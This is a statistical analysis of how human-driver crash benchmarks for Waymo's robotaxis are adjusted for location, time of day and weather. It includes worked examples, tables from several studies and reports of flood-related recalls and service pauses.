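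Freeway results will also take longer to become reliable, because the human crash rate is lower there. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many freeway miles a fleet needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A fleet whose rate of police-reported crashes is 75% below the human rate needs 1.8 to 6.5 million miles, depending on the city, while one whose rate is 25% below needs 21 to 75 million. For fatal crashes, a 75% reduction would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles to detect.

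### From county averages to map cells

Crash risk also varies within a city, and a taxi service drives where its passengers are. Chen and colleagues at Waymo therefore adjusted the county benchmarks that Scanlon and others at the company had published in 2023. Their aim was to estimate how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo, in the same proportions.

They began with police-reported crashes from 2022 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets and mapped each crash. When a California record lacked coordinates, they looked up its street names with Google's geocoding service. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres (half a square mile) using S2, Google's grid for indexing the Earth's surface.

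The human mileage in each cell came from the federal road database, which gives the average daily traffic on each stretch of the larger roads. Traffic multiplied by length gives vehicle miles. If 20,000 vehicles a day use a 1.5-mile street, they drive 30,000 miles a day, or about 11 million a year. If a third of the street lies in one cell and the rest in the next, the first cell gets 3.65 million of those miles and the second 7.3 million. The traffic counts include trucks and buses, so Chen and colleagues used them only to estimate each cell's share of the driving, then scaled the miles to match the county's total for passenger vehicles on surface streets.

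Chen and colleagues then weighted each cell's human crash rate by the number of miles Waymo drove there, using its 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. They left out the roughly 0.01% of those miles that fell in cells with no human mileage.

The table shows the adjusted benchmark divided by the plain county benchmark, with 90% intervals.

| County | Police-reported | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death | Death |
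|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.32 (1.25–1.40) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.12 (1.09–1.14) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 1.24 (1.18–1.30) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

The adjustment raised the benchmarks in San Francisco by 10% to 47%. For example, the human rate of police-reported crashes there went from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The benchmarks rose by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, and the change in Los Angeles ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The 10% increase in San Francisco and the 7% decrease in Los Angeles are both for fatal crashes, which are so few that the true effect could be in either direction.

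Most of the benchmarks rose because Waymo's cars drove less in residential areas than people did, and more in commercial districts and on the routes between dense neighbourhoods, where people crash more often per mile. The figures apply only to the miles Chen and colleagues studied. In San Francisco the multiplier was below 1 at first, when Waymo drove mainly in the quieter Sunset district.

Dividing an existing result's rate ratio by a multiplier gives the adjusted ratio. The largest multiplier in the table, 1.47, turns an 80% reduction (a ratio of 0.20) into an 86% reduction (0.20 ÷ 1.47 = 0.136). The adjustment matters more for a fleet whose crash rate is close to the human rate. The same multiplier turns a ratio of 1.2 into 0.82, so a fleet whose crash rate appeared to be 20% above the human rate now appears to be 18% below it.

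Waymo introduced the adjustment on the hub in October 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). At that time, the adjustment raised the combined injury benchmark for Waymo's cities from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, or 29%, and the airbag benchmark by 18%. Waymo still offers comparisons with the unadjusted benchmarks as a download.

### What the cells leave out

The federal database has no traffic counts for individual local roads. States estimate the total driving on these roads, but not where in the county it happens. When Chen and colleagues scaled their mileage up to the county total, they in effect spread the missing miles in proportion to traffic on the larger roads. But they counted crashes on local roads in the cells where the crashes happened.

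An invented county with two cells, A and B, shows the effect. People drive 10 million miles in each cell and have four crashes per million miles, so each cell has 40 crashes. All the driving in A is on roads with traffic counts, but half the driving in B is on local roads without them. The database therefore shows 10 million miles in A and 5 million in B. Scaling these to the true total of 20 million gives 13.3 and 6.7 million miles, and so crash rates of 3.0 and 6.0 per million miles. The benchmark would be 3.6 for a fleet with 80% of its miles in A and 5.4 for one with 80% in B, although the correct figure is 4.0 for both.

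The error could make Waymo's benchmark too low or too high. Waymo's cars did more of their driving in commercial districts than human drivers did. If those cells have less local-road traffic than residential ones, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than it appears. But a dense city centre can also have many small streets without traffic counts, which would make the benchmark too high.

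Half a square mile can also contain both a fast six-lane road and a quiet back street. If a robotaxi's route planner sends it disproportionately onto one of them, the cell average is wrong for it. The distribution of crashes by speed limit gives some reason for concern. In the insurance institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human drivers'. The limit was unknown for 24% of the human crashes. As of June 2024, Waymo's cars did not use roads with limits above 50 mph.

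These percentages do not measure the risk per mile on each kind of road, and Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit. National figures suggest that road type matters, at least for deaths. In 2023 there were 0.94 deaths per 100 million miles on local roads, compared with 1.60 on all surface streets. If a fleet spent more of its time on slow local streets than people do in the same cells, its benchmark for fatal crashes would be too high.

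Smaller cells would reduce this problem, but police often record a crash's location only roughly, so more crashes would be assigned to the wrong cell. Adjusting for the hour as well requires other data. For *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues got this data from the traffic-data company Inrix.

### Standardising the insurance institute's cities

Teoh and colleagues pooled crashes and miles from four urban areas, so their human rate of 4.06 is weighted by where people drove rather than where Waymo drove. Los Angeles had 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco had 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's.

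The tables contain enough detail to correct for where the miles were driven. Multiplying each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same miles.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 130.7 | 31 | 0.24 |
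| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38.4 | 25 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 20.7 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.04 |
| All four | 50.0 | 3.84 | 191.8 | 64 | 0.33 |

Standardising changes the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the ratio from 0.32 to 0.33. The change is small because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles than people did both in San Francisco, where the human rate is low, and in Phoenix, where it is high, and the two effects nearly cancel out. For injury crashes, the same calculation gives about 69 expected crashes against Waymo's 14, and the ratio changes from 0.19 to 0.20.

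Standardising by year as well as by city gives 206 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.31. Most of the increase in expected crashes comes from Phoenix, where official human mileage fell by 18% from 2023 to 2024 while crashes stayed almost level, which raised the human crash rate sharply. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting. Splitting the data by year gives the unusual 2024 Phoenix rate more weight, because Waymo did most of its driving that year, so the ratio of 0.33 from standardising by city alone is preferable. Both ratios lie well within the study's 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

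The ratios differ between cities by much more than the combined ratio changed. Waymo's rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 76% below it in Phoenix. The software may perform less well in San Francisco, or the human benchmark there may be too low.

### Waymo's results by city

Waymo's own figures go up to June 2026 and include the adjustment by map cell. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, a 2025 journal paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same adjustment and covered 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage by city and year from that paper. The hub now covers nearly five times that distance. The table's expected crashes are the benchmark multiplied by Waymo's miles.

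| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Reduction, injury crashes | Reduction, airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 | 84% | 90% |
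| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 | 87% | 92% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,023 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Differences between cities in Waymo's crash rate reduction therefore depend mostly on the benchmarks. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, so its benchmark is the most important number in Waymo's overall result.

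The result does not depend on San Francisco alone. At the human crash rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the five benchmarks, people would have had about 529 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 182, which is 66% fewer.

Removing Waymo's corrections gives a similar figure. If the adjustment by map cell still raises the injury benchmark by 29%, as it did in 2024, the reduction would be 77% without that adjustment. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would make it 66%.

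### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

The insurance institute's study puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.28 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 is more than five times as high, although both figures exclude freeways and come from police reports.

Some of the gap is easy to trace. Waymo's benchmark includes the correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report, and removing it lowers 6.71 to 4.56. (The correction may be modest for this city. San Francisco's health department compared police and hospital records and found that 28% to 39% of severely injured road users were missing from the police reports, as Scanlon and colleagues mention in their freeway paper.)

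Reweighting by map cell accounts for another part. Dividing 4.56 by the San Francisco multiplier of 1.38 gives 3.31. But that multiplier is based on miles driven up to June 2024, and Waymo's Bay Area service has grown since.

The type of vehicle matters little. Waymo's benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, while the institute also included trucks, buses and motorcycles. In national data, including them lowers the human rate by about 5%, and adjusting for this brings Waymo's figure to 3.15. The years matter slightly more. Until at least September 2025, Waymo's benchmark used crashes from 2022, and the institute's rate for 2022 alone was 1.40.

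| Step | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 6.71 |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 4.56 |
| Without the reweighting by map cell | 3.31 |
| With all types of vehicle | 3.15 |
| Insurance institute, 2022 only | 1.40 |
| Insurance institute, 2022 to 2024 | 1.28 |

The remaining difference, 3.15 against 1.40, is a factor of about 2.2. Rates for police-reported crashes of every severity differ by a similar factor. Chen and colleagues had an unadjusted rate of 5.86 in 2022, and Teoh and colleagues had one of 2.55. Neither rate is corrected for unreported crashes or reweighted, so the rest of the gap must come from something other than those adjustments.

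Chen and colleagues covered San Francisco County, while the institute's urban area also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. This difference could explain the whole remaining gap. If the county had a tenth of the area's street miles and a rate of 5.86, the rest of the area would need a rate of about 2.2 to produce the average of 2.55. That is low compared with the other cities in the study, but not impossible.

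The data could also explain some of it. California's crash records often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues matched city and region names to a map of the urban area. Any crash they missed lowered the human rate, because the miles were still counted. Street crashes misfiled as freeway crashes would also lower it. For mileage, the institute used a federal table for urban areas, while Waymo's researchers, in their recent work, subtract freeway miles from the state's total for each county. In the federal table, San Francisco's street mileage rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while crashes fell by 4%, which helps explain why the institute's rate for all years is lower than its rate for 2022.

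In Phoenix, the institute's human rate of police-reported crashes in 2022 was 4.21 per million miles, and Chen and colleagues had 4.31 for Maricopa County. The two methods can therefore agree closely, which makes a general fault in either one less likely. Waymo's method also does not produce higher human crash rates everywhere. In Los Angeles, its injury benchmark is 1.26 without the correction for unreported crashes and the 2024 reweighting, which is below the institute's 1.75.

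The published figures do not show how much of San Francisco's remaining gap comes from the area and how much from the records or the mileage. To find out, someone would have to calculate the rate for San Francisco County with the institute's method. Teoh and colleagues considered using county mileage but decided against it because doing so would have taken a lot of time and required assumptions about how the federal mileage tables fit together. Waymo's figures are easier to check because one of the company's downloads lists human crashes, human miles and Waymo's miles for every map cell.

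The county is probably the better match for the period the institute studied, because Waymo's driverless cars operated mostly within it. Waymo's 25 crashes in San Francisco would give a ratio of 0.27 instead of 0.65 if measured against the county rate of 5.86. The ratio for all four cities would fall from 0.33 to 0.26, a much larger change than standardising by city makes.

An error in Waymo's benchmark would move its results in the opposite direction. If that error accounted for the whole unexplained factor of 2.2, the expected injury crashes in San Francisco would fall from 553 to about 250, and Waymo's reduction there would fall from 90% to 78%. Across all five areas, the reduction would fall from 82% to 75%.

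## Matching time of day and day of week

A benchmark matched only by place averages over the whole day, but robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles late at night than people do. Waymo reports that people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., while its fleet drives about four times that share, or roughly 6%. People crash most often per mile in those hours, partly because more of them are drunk or tired (whether such drivers belong in the benchmark is a separate question). An all-day benchmark is therefore too strict for a fleet that drives more at night than people do, and too lenient for one that drives only by day.

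Standardisation works for time as it does for place, with miles grouped into blocks of hours. It requires human mileage by hour, which the federal road database lacks.

### The first attempt, in San Francisco

Chen and colleagues found human mileage by time of day for only one of their three counties, San Francisco, and only for 2016. The county's transportation authority had estimated how many miles people drove in each of five periods of the day for a report on ride-hailing and congestion. Chen and colleagues combined these estimates with police-reported crashes from the same year, then reweighted the crash rates to match the hours when Waymo's vehicles drove. The crash rates in the table are multiples of the all-day average.

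| Period | Human miles | Waymo miles | Police-reported crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 a.m. | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 | 1.87 | 1.07 |
| 6 to 9 a.m. | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 3:30 to 6:30 p.m. | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.48 |

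People drove more than half their miles between 6 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., compared with a quarter for Waymo's cars. Matching the benchmark to Waymo's hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes, 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious injury crashes. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2%, with a 90% interval from 14% lower to 12% higher.

The serious injury figure does not match the table. Weighting the table's crash rates by Waymo's miles gives an increase of 19%, and rounding cannot explain the difference, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The other increases match the paper's figures to within about a percentage point.

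The data were also crude. The last period ran from the evening rush to closing time, so it combined the dangerous hours after midnight with a much longer and safer evening. The mileage covered freeways as well as streets, and all vehicles instead of only passenger vehicles, and it predated Waymo's miles by years.

Chen and colleagues could not combine this correction with the one for location, because the county's estimates did not show where people drove at each hour. Multiplying the two corrections together works only if place and hour affect risk independently and people's driving is spread over the city in the same way at all hours.

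Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, at any hour. They drive 20% of their miles at night, and 60% of those night miles are downtown, compared with 10% of their daytime miles. Their overall rate is 2.8, but it is 2.4 by day and 4.4 at night, even though darkness itself adds no risk. If a self-driving fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown and half its miles at night, matching only by place multiplies its human benchmark by 1.57, and matching only by time multiplies it by 1.21. Applying both adjustments multiplies the benchmark by 1.91, but the correct factor is 1.57, because the time adjustment counts the downtown risk a second time.

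The product can also be too low, for example if streets full of bars become especially dangerous after midnight. An accurate adjustment requires human mileage for each place at each hour.

### Four counties and 127 million miles

Two years later, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter* (2026), obtained that mileage by combining state crash and mileage data with detailed traffic volumes from Inrix. All four authors work for Waymo. Their data on human drivers covered surface streets in Maricopa County, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Travis County, which contains Austin, in 2023. Waymo's crash data came from its federal reports up to September 2025, by which time its cars had driven 127 million driverless miles.

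Human crash rates were highest at night and on weekends, and peaked between midnight and 4 a.m. In those four hours they were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. People driving where and when Waymo drove would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall.

The last column of the table below undoes that multiplier, to show roughly how Waymo would compare with the overall human rate.

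| Outcome | Reduction, matched by place and time | 95% interval | Reduction without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% | 69% to 75% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% | 76% to 80% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% | 78% to 100% | 83% to 86% |

Matching adds between 4 and 13 percentage points. Most of Waymo's reported advantage is there without it.

For injury and airbag crashes, Waymo's rate was significantly lower than human drivers' in every block of hours that Scanlon and colleagues examined. For serious injuries, it was significantly lower in only three: midnight to 4 a.m. on weekdays, the same hours on weekends, and 8 p.m. to midnight on weekdays. This doesn't show that the cars do worse at other hours, because Waymo has had so few serious crashes that most blocks probably contain none, and even zero crashes is statistically significant only where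 human drivers would have had about four over the same miles. Human drivers reach that number in the fewest miles at the hours when their risk is highest.

According to Waymo, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had, and 189 of these (53%) fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The company's post calls those eight hours "overnight", but it uses the same word for midnight to 4 a.m. when it gives the 1.5% share of human miles. Because the two percentages cover different hours, they don't show that half the benefit comes from 1.5% of the driving. The 53% also doesn't show that the software prevents a larger share of crashes at night. If it prevented 82% of crashes at every hour, 53% of the avoided crashes would fall between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. as long as 53% of the expected ones did.

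The effect of matching hours can't be isolated from the published figures. If 359 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, the expected number was about 438, or 3.4 per million miles. The benchmark on Waymo's data hub, which Waymo still matches by place alone, is 3.77. Adding the late hours should have raised the benchmark, yet the study's is lower. The two also differ in coverage, since the hub includes Atlanta and another nine months of driving, and they may use human data from different years.

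### What the overnight hours can explain

A simple calculation illustrates the size of that effect. Suppose people have 100 crashes in 100 million miles. They drive 1.5 million of those miles between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rate is four times the average, so they have 6 crashes in those hours. The other 94 crashes happen over 98.5 million miles, a rate of 0.954 per million, compared with 1 per million overall.

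If a fleet drives 6 million of its 100 million miles overnight, human drivers would be expected to have 24 crashes over those miles and 89.7 over the other 94 million. The expected total is 113.7 crashes, which raises the benchmark by about 14%.

In general, if *h* is the human share of miles in the risky hours, *f* is the fleet's share and *k* is the human crash rate in those hours as a multiple of the average:

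**Benchmark multiplier = 1 + (f − h) × (k − 1) ÷ (1 − h)**

The table applies this with *h* at 1.5%.

| Fleet's overnight share | Overnight rate 2 × average | 4 × average | 6 × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 6% | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| 15% | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.69 |

With Waymo's share at 6%, applying the study's highest weekend figure, 6.23, to every night of the week would raise the benchmark by only 24%. The multiplier would reach 1.41, the bottom of the study's range, only if people crashed about ten times as often overnight as on average. The overnight hours therefore cannot account for the multiplier.

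Much of the rest must come from location. Dividing 1.41 and 1.71 by 1.14 leaves 1.24 and 1.50, a range that overlaps the location multipliers of 1.19 to 1.38 that Chen and colleagues found for injury crashes. The evening also contributes, since Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving between the end of rush hour and midnight than people do. In the example, only 21% of the fleet's expected crashes fall in the hours after midnight, so the evening probably accounts for much of the 53%.

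### How good is the hourly mileage?

The example depends heavily on the figure of 1.5% for the share of miles people drive overnight, when the roads are emptiest. If people drove 2% of their miles overnight, the same 6 crashes would be spread over 2 million miles instead of 1.5 million. The overnight crash rate would fall from four times the average to three times, and the benchmark would rise by 8% instead of 14%.

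Companies such as Inrix estimate traffic largely from probes, which are vehicles and phones that transmit their position. Inrix (2025) describes its current product as a blend of probe data and third-party sources that covers more than 3 million miles of road, by direction and time of day. Inrix's finest time resolution is 15 minutes. Probes are typically only 2% to 10% of traffic, so the vendor has to scale up their counts. At 5%, a street with 2,000 cars an hour yields 100 probes an hour, and a street with 40 cars an hour at 3 a.m. yields two.

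The best independent evidence on such estimates is the Eastern Transportation Coalition's *TDM Validation Activity* (2023). The coalition, a partnership of 17 states and the District of Columbia, compared estimates from four vendors, including Inrix, with counts from permanent traffic counters at about 250 points in North Carolina. The main test ran from mid-December 2022 to the end of January 2023, and the state took its counts offline so that the vendors could not copy them. The public report identifies the vendors only by letter, so readers cannot tell which results are Inrix's.

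All the vendors that supplied hourly counts were less accurate when traffic was light, and one tended to overestimate it then. The evaluators left hours with fewer than 100 vehicles out of their error charts because the large percentage errors in those hours would have obscured the rest. Three of the four vendors estimated a daily or monthly figure first and then divided it among the hours. One of these three gave weekends almost the same daily pattern as weekdays, which would make its estimates unsuitable for studying Saturday nights. Only the vendor that estimated hours directly showed the drop in traffic on Christmas Day.

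Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over a whole county and year, but systematic errors do not. If the data overstate traffic at 3 a.m., the human crash rate at that hour comes out too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is. Understating traffic has the opposite effect. An error of the same percentage at every hour doesn't bias the comparison, as long as the overall mileage comes from the state's own totals.

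Noisy mileage estimates in small time slices tend to raise the human benchmark, which makes the self-driving fleet look safer by comparison. Suppose a slice has one crash in 100,000 human miles, a true rate of 10 per million, and the traffic data are equally likely to show 50,000 or 150,000 miles. The estimated rate is then either 20 or 6.7, which averages 13.3. The mileage estimate is right on average, but the crash rate is a third too high because underestimating the miles raises the rate more than overestimating them by the same amount lowers it. Larger slices reduce this bias but hide more of the real variation in risk.

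The difference in years matters less. The human data are from 2023, while Waymo drove about 77 million of its 127 million miles in 2025. If human injury crash rates had fallen by 10% between those years, the 82% reduction would be 80%.

The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study, but outsiders cannot repeat it from public data because the mileage files on Waymo's hub don't include the hour and Inrix's data are a commercial product. In their earlier paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues urged operators to release mileage detailed enough to handle confounders. They suggested releasing totals rather than precise GPS traces, which could compromise privacy. Totals would be enough for this adjustment. Miles by county in four-hour blocks, split into weekdays and weekends, would take 48 numbers for the four counties and would not reveal any individual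 trip.

### Working without hourly mileage

An analyst who has only a fleet's total mileage can leave the hours from midnight to 4 a.m. out of the comparison. Crash reports on both sides give the time, so crashes in those hours are easy to remove. The miles driven then must also be removed, but a rough estimate is good enough because they are a small part of the total.

Suppose a fleet has 60 crashes in 100 million miles. Ten of the crashes happened overnight, but the overnight share of miles could be anywhere from 1.5% to 10%. The other 50 crashes then happened over 90 to 98.5 million miles, which gives a ratio between 0.53 and 0.58 against the human rate of 0.954 from the example above. The overnight ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.67, which is too wide a range to be useful. The daytime comparison is much firmer, but it leaves out the hours when people's crash rate is highest.

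To keep night driving in the comparison, the analyst can use data from permanent traffic counters to find the share of a week's traffic that falls in each block of hours. Many states run these counters, and some publish the data online. Multiplying the county's total mileage by a block's share gives the human miles for that block. For example, if people drive 10 billion miles a year in a county and 1.5% of traffic falls between midnight and 4 a.m., the overnight mileage is 150 million, and 600 crashes in those hours over the year make a rate of 4 per million miles.

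In North Carolina, interstates have more traffic counters than any other class of road, but interstate traffic at 2 a.m. is very different from traffic on a street lined with bars. Counters on city streets are a better match for a robotaxi service. Repeating the calculation with several of them shows how much the result depends on which counter is used.

Readers can't know a fleet's hours unless the operator discloses them, but they can use the formula to check whether night driving could plausibly explain a high crash rate. If a fleet crashes 20% more often than human drivers, and the human crash rate overnight is four times the average, the fleet's hours would explain the whole excess only if it drove about 8% of its miles overnight. That is more than five times the human share, which is plausible for a service built around nightlife but not for a delivery company.

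The formula can also adjust published results that lack hourly data. For police-reportable crashes in four urban areas, the published ratio, standardised by city, was 0.33. If Waymo's overnight share was already 6% in the years up to 2024, the adjusted ratio would be 0.29. That probably overcorrects, because a fourfold overnight rate is likely to be too high for police-reported crashes. In San Francisco, police-reported crashes of all kinds rose less in the evening and night than airbag crashes did.

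## Weather, light and road surface

Matching by hour accounts for some of the effect of darkness, but not for rain or snow. Analysts adjust for weather less than for any other main confounder, because no public source gives the number of miles people drive in the rain. To estimate that number, an analyst has to combine vehicle counts from traffic counters with rainfall records from weather stations.

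Waymo argues on its data hub that comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. For weather, this holds only if the cars drive whenever people do. Waymo suspends its service during some storms, but the human benchmark for a county includes the crashes people have in those storms.

### How much rain and snow raise crash risk

The best evidence on human drivers comes from matched designs. A researcher compares the number of crashes during a rainy day or hour with the number during a dry one at the same place and a similar time, so that the roads and most of the drivers are the same.

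*Effects of rainfall on vehicle crashes in six U.S. states* (2017) paired whole days in this way. *Precipitation Effects on Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Tamerius, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) paired hours, using weather radar and more than 600,000 crashes in Iowa. *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Black and Mote, 2015) matched periods of snow, sleet or ice with dry periods in 13 US cities.

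In *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2019), Stevens, Schreck and colleagues took a related approach to 125,012 fatal crashes, leaving out those in which police had noted alcohol or drugs. They used radar to check whether rain or snow was falling at the place and time of each crash, and how often it falls there at that hour and time of year. Rain or snow was falling at 7.7% of the crashes, but only 5.8% of the time at the same places, hours and times of year.

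*Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) uses regression instead of matched pairs to compare snowy days with dry days across 48 states from 1975 to 2000. In the table, 1 means the same risk as in dry weather.

| Study | Weather | All crashes | Injury crashes or injuries | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effects of rainfall on vehicle crashes in six U.S. states* | Rainy days | 1.10 | 1.08 | |
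| The same | Days with over 50 mm of rain | 1.51 | 1.38 | |
| Tamerius and colleagues | Hours with rain or snow | 1.69 | | |
| Stevens and colleagues | Rain or snow falling at the time | | | 1.34 |
| The same | Heavy rain or snow (over 7.6 mm an hour) | | | 2.46 |
| Black and Mote | Snow, sleet or freezing rain | 1.19 | 1.13 | |
| Eisenberg and Warner | Snowy days | 1.45 (damage only) | 1.23 | 0.93 |

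The estimates differ partly because a "rainy day" usually includes many dry hours, which dilute the effect. The effect also depends on the intensity of the rain or snow. In the radar data, the risk of a fatal crash in light rain or snow was only about 1.3 times the risk in dry weather. In Iowa, the increase in crashes ranged from almost nothing for some rain to 3.7 times for some frozen precipitation.

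The effect also varies by time of day. Rain and snow raised the risk of a fatal crash by 60% in the morning rush but hardly at all overnight, probably because there were fewer other cars to hit. Robotaxis drive many late-night miles, so adjusting for rain with an all-day average would raise their benchmark too much.

Snowy days had 45% more damage-only crashes than dry days but 7% fewer fatal ones. In HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, Eisenberg attributed this to slower driving, which makes crashes less severe, and to fewer people driving. National totals for 2019 to 2023 fit the same pattern. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program* page, 13% of damage-only crashes happened in bad weather, compared with 11% of injury crashes and 9% of fatal ones.

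All the figures in the table compare periods of time, but a fleet's benchmark needs risk per mile. If people drive less in bad weather, the relative risk per mile is higher than the table's figures. With 10% less traffic, the 34% increase in fatal crashes becomes a 49% increase per mile (1.34 ÷ 0.9 = 1.49). If traffic fell by more than 7% on snowy days, the fatal crash rate per mile went up even though the number of fatal crashes went down.

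*Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites one of the few estimates per unit of distance, from research by Khattak and others on US Interstates. The research found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle kilometres in snowstorms and 0.41 in clear weather, a 14-fold difference. That is much larger than the 45% increase in damage-only crashes on snowy days. Lighter traffic can't explain the whole gap, because traffic would have to fall by about 90%. Snowstorms are also worse than the average snowy day, and slippery roads may be especially dangerous at Interstate speeds.

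### When robotaxis stop driving

Waymo has narrowed its operating domain because of floods. In April 2026, one of its empty cars in San Antonio detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried the car into a creek. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. It said in its recall filing that it had used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The filing doesn't specify how much rain triggers the limits. Waymo told FOX 4 that it was limiting access to areas prone to flash floods during intense rain (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

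Despite the limits, an empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May, before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash-flood alerts that Waymo monitors. The next day, Waymo said it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April, so five of Waymo's 11 cities were without service, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

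San Francisco has had several shorter pauses. Waymo stopped service there at Christmas 2025 after a flash-flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). It stopped again on 18 November 2026, after flooded streets trapped several robotaxis and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, at 4 a.m. on the Monday of Thanksgiving week, it paused service across the whole Bay Area before a storm arrived, while city officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

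There is much less evidence on snow. Waymo says on its hub that the cities covered there have no appreciable snowfall, so its published crash rates cannot show how its cars would perform on snow or ice.

A fleet that pauses service in storms drives easier miles than people who keep driving. Suppose people drive 98 million miles in ordinary weather, with four crashes per million miles, and 2 million miles in storms, with ten per million. Their overall rate is 4.12. A fleet that drives exactly as well as people in ordinary weather, but doesn't drive in storms, has a rate of 4.0 and looks 3% safer.

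Pausing in storms can also hide a weakness in the software. If the same fleet had 40 crashes per million miles in storms, driving 2% of its miles in them would raise its overall rate to 4.72, which is 15% above the human rate. Keeping such a fleet off the road during storms is a sensible safety measure, and its rate of 4.0 is accurate for the driving it did, but that rate would be a poor forecast for a service that had to run in all weather.

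Crash rates also leave out some of the problems that occur in a flood. A robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything may delay an ambulance, but it isn't counted as a crash.

### Wet roads and darkness in the crash data

In the insurance institute's study, 3% of Waymo's crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not have the mileage needed to convert these shares into risks, nor the shares of crashes in the dark (41% for Waymo and 27% for human drivers). A fleet's share of crashes on wet roads can be low because it drives well in the rain, because it seldom drives in the rain, or because it has many crashes on dry roads.

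Dividing the crashes in each condition by total miles gives slightly more information. The ratio in the last column would be correct for a condition if Waymo's cars and people drove the same share of their miles in it.

| Condition | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles of all driving | Human drivers, per million miles of all driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
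| Dry road | 62 | 1.24 | 3.83 | 0.32 |
| Dark | 26 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
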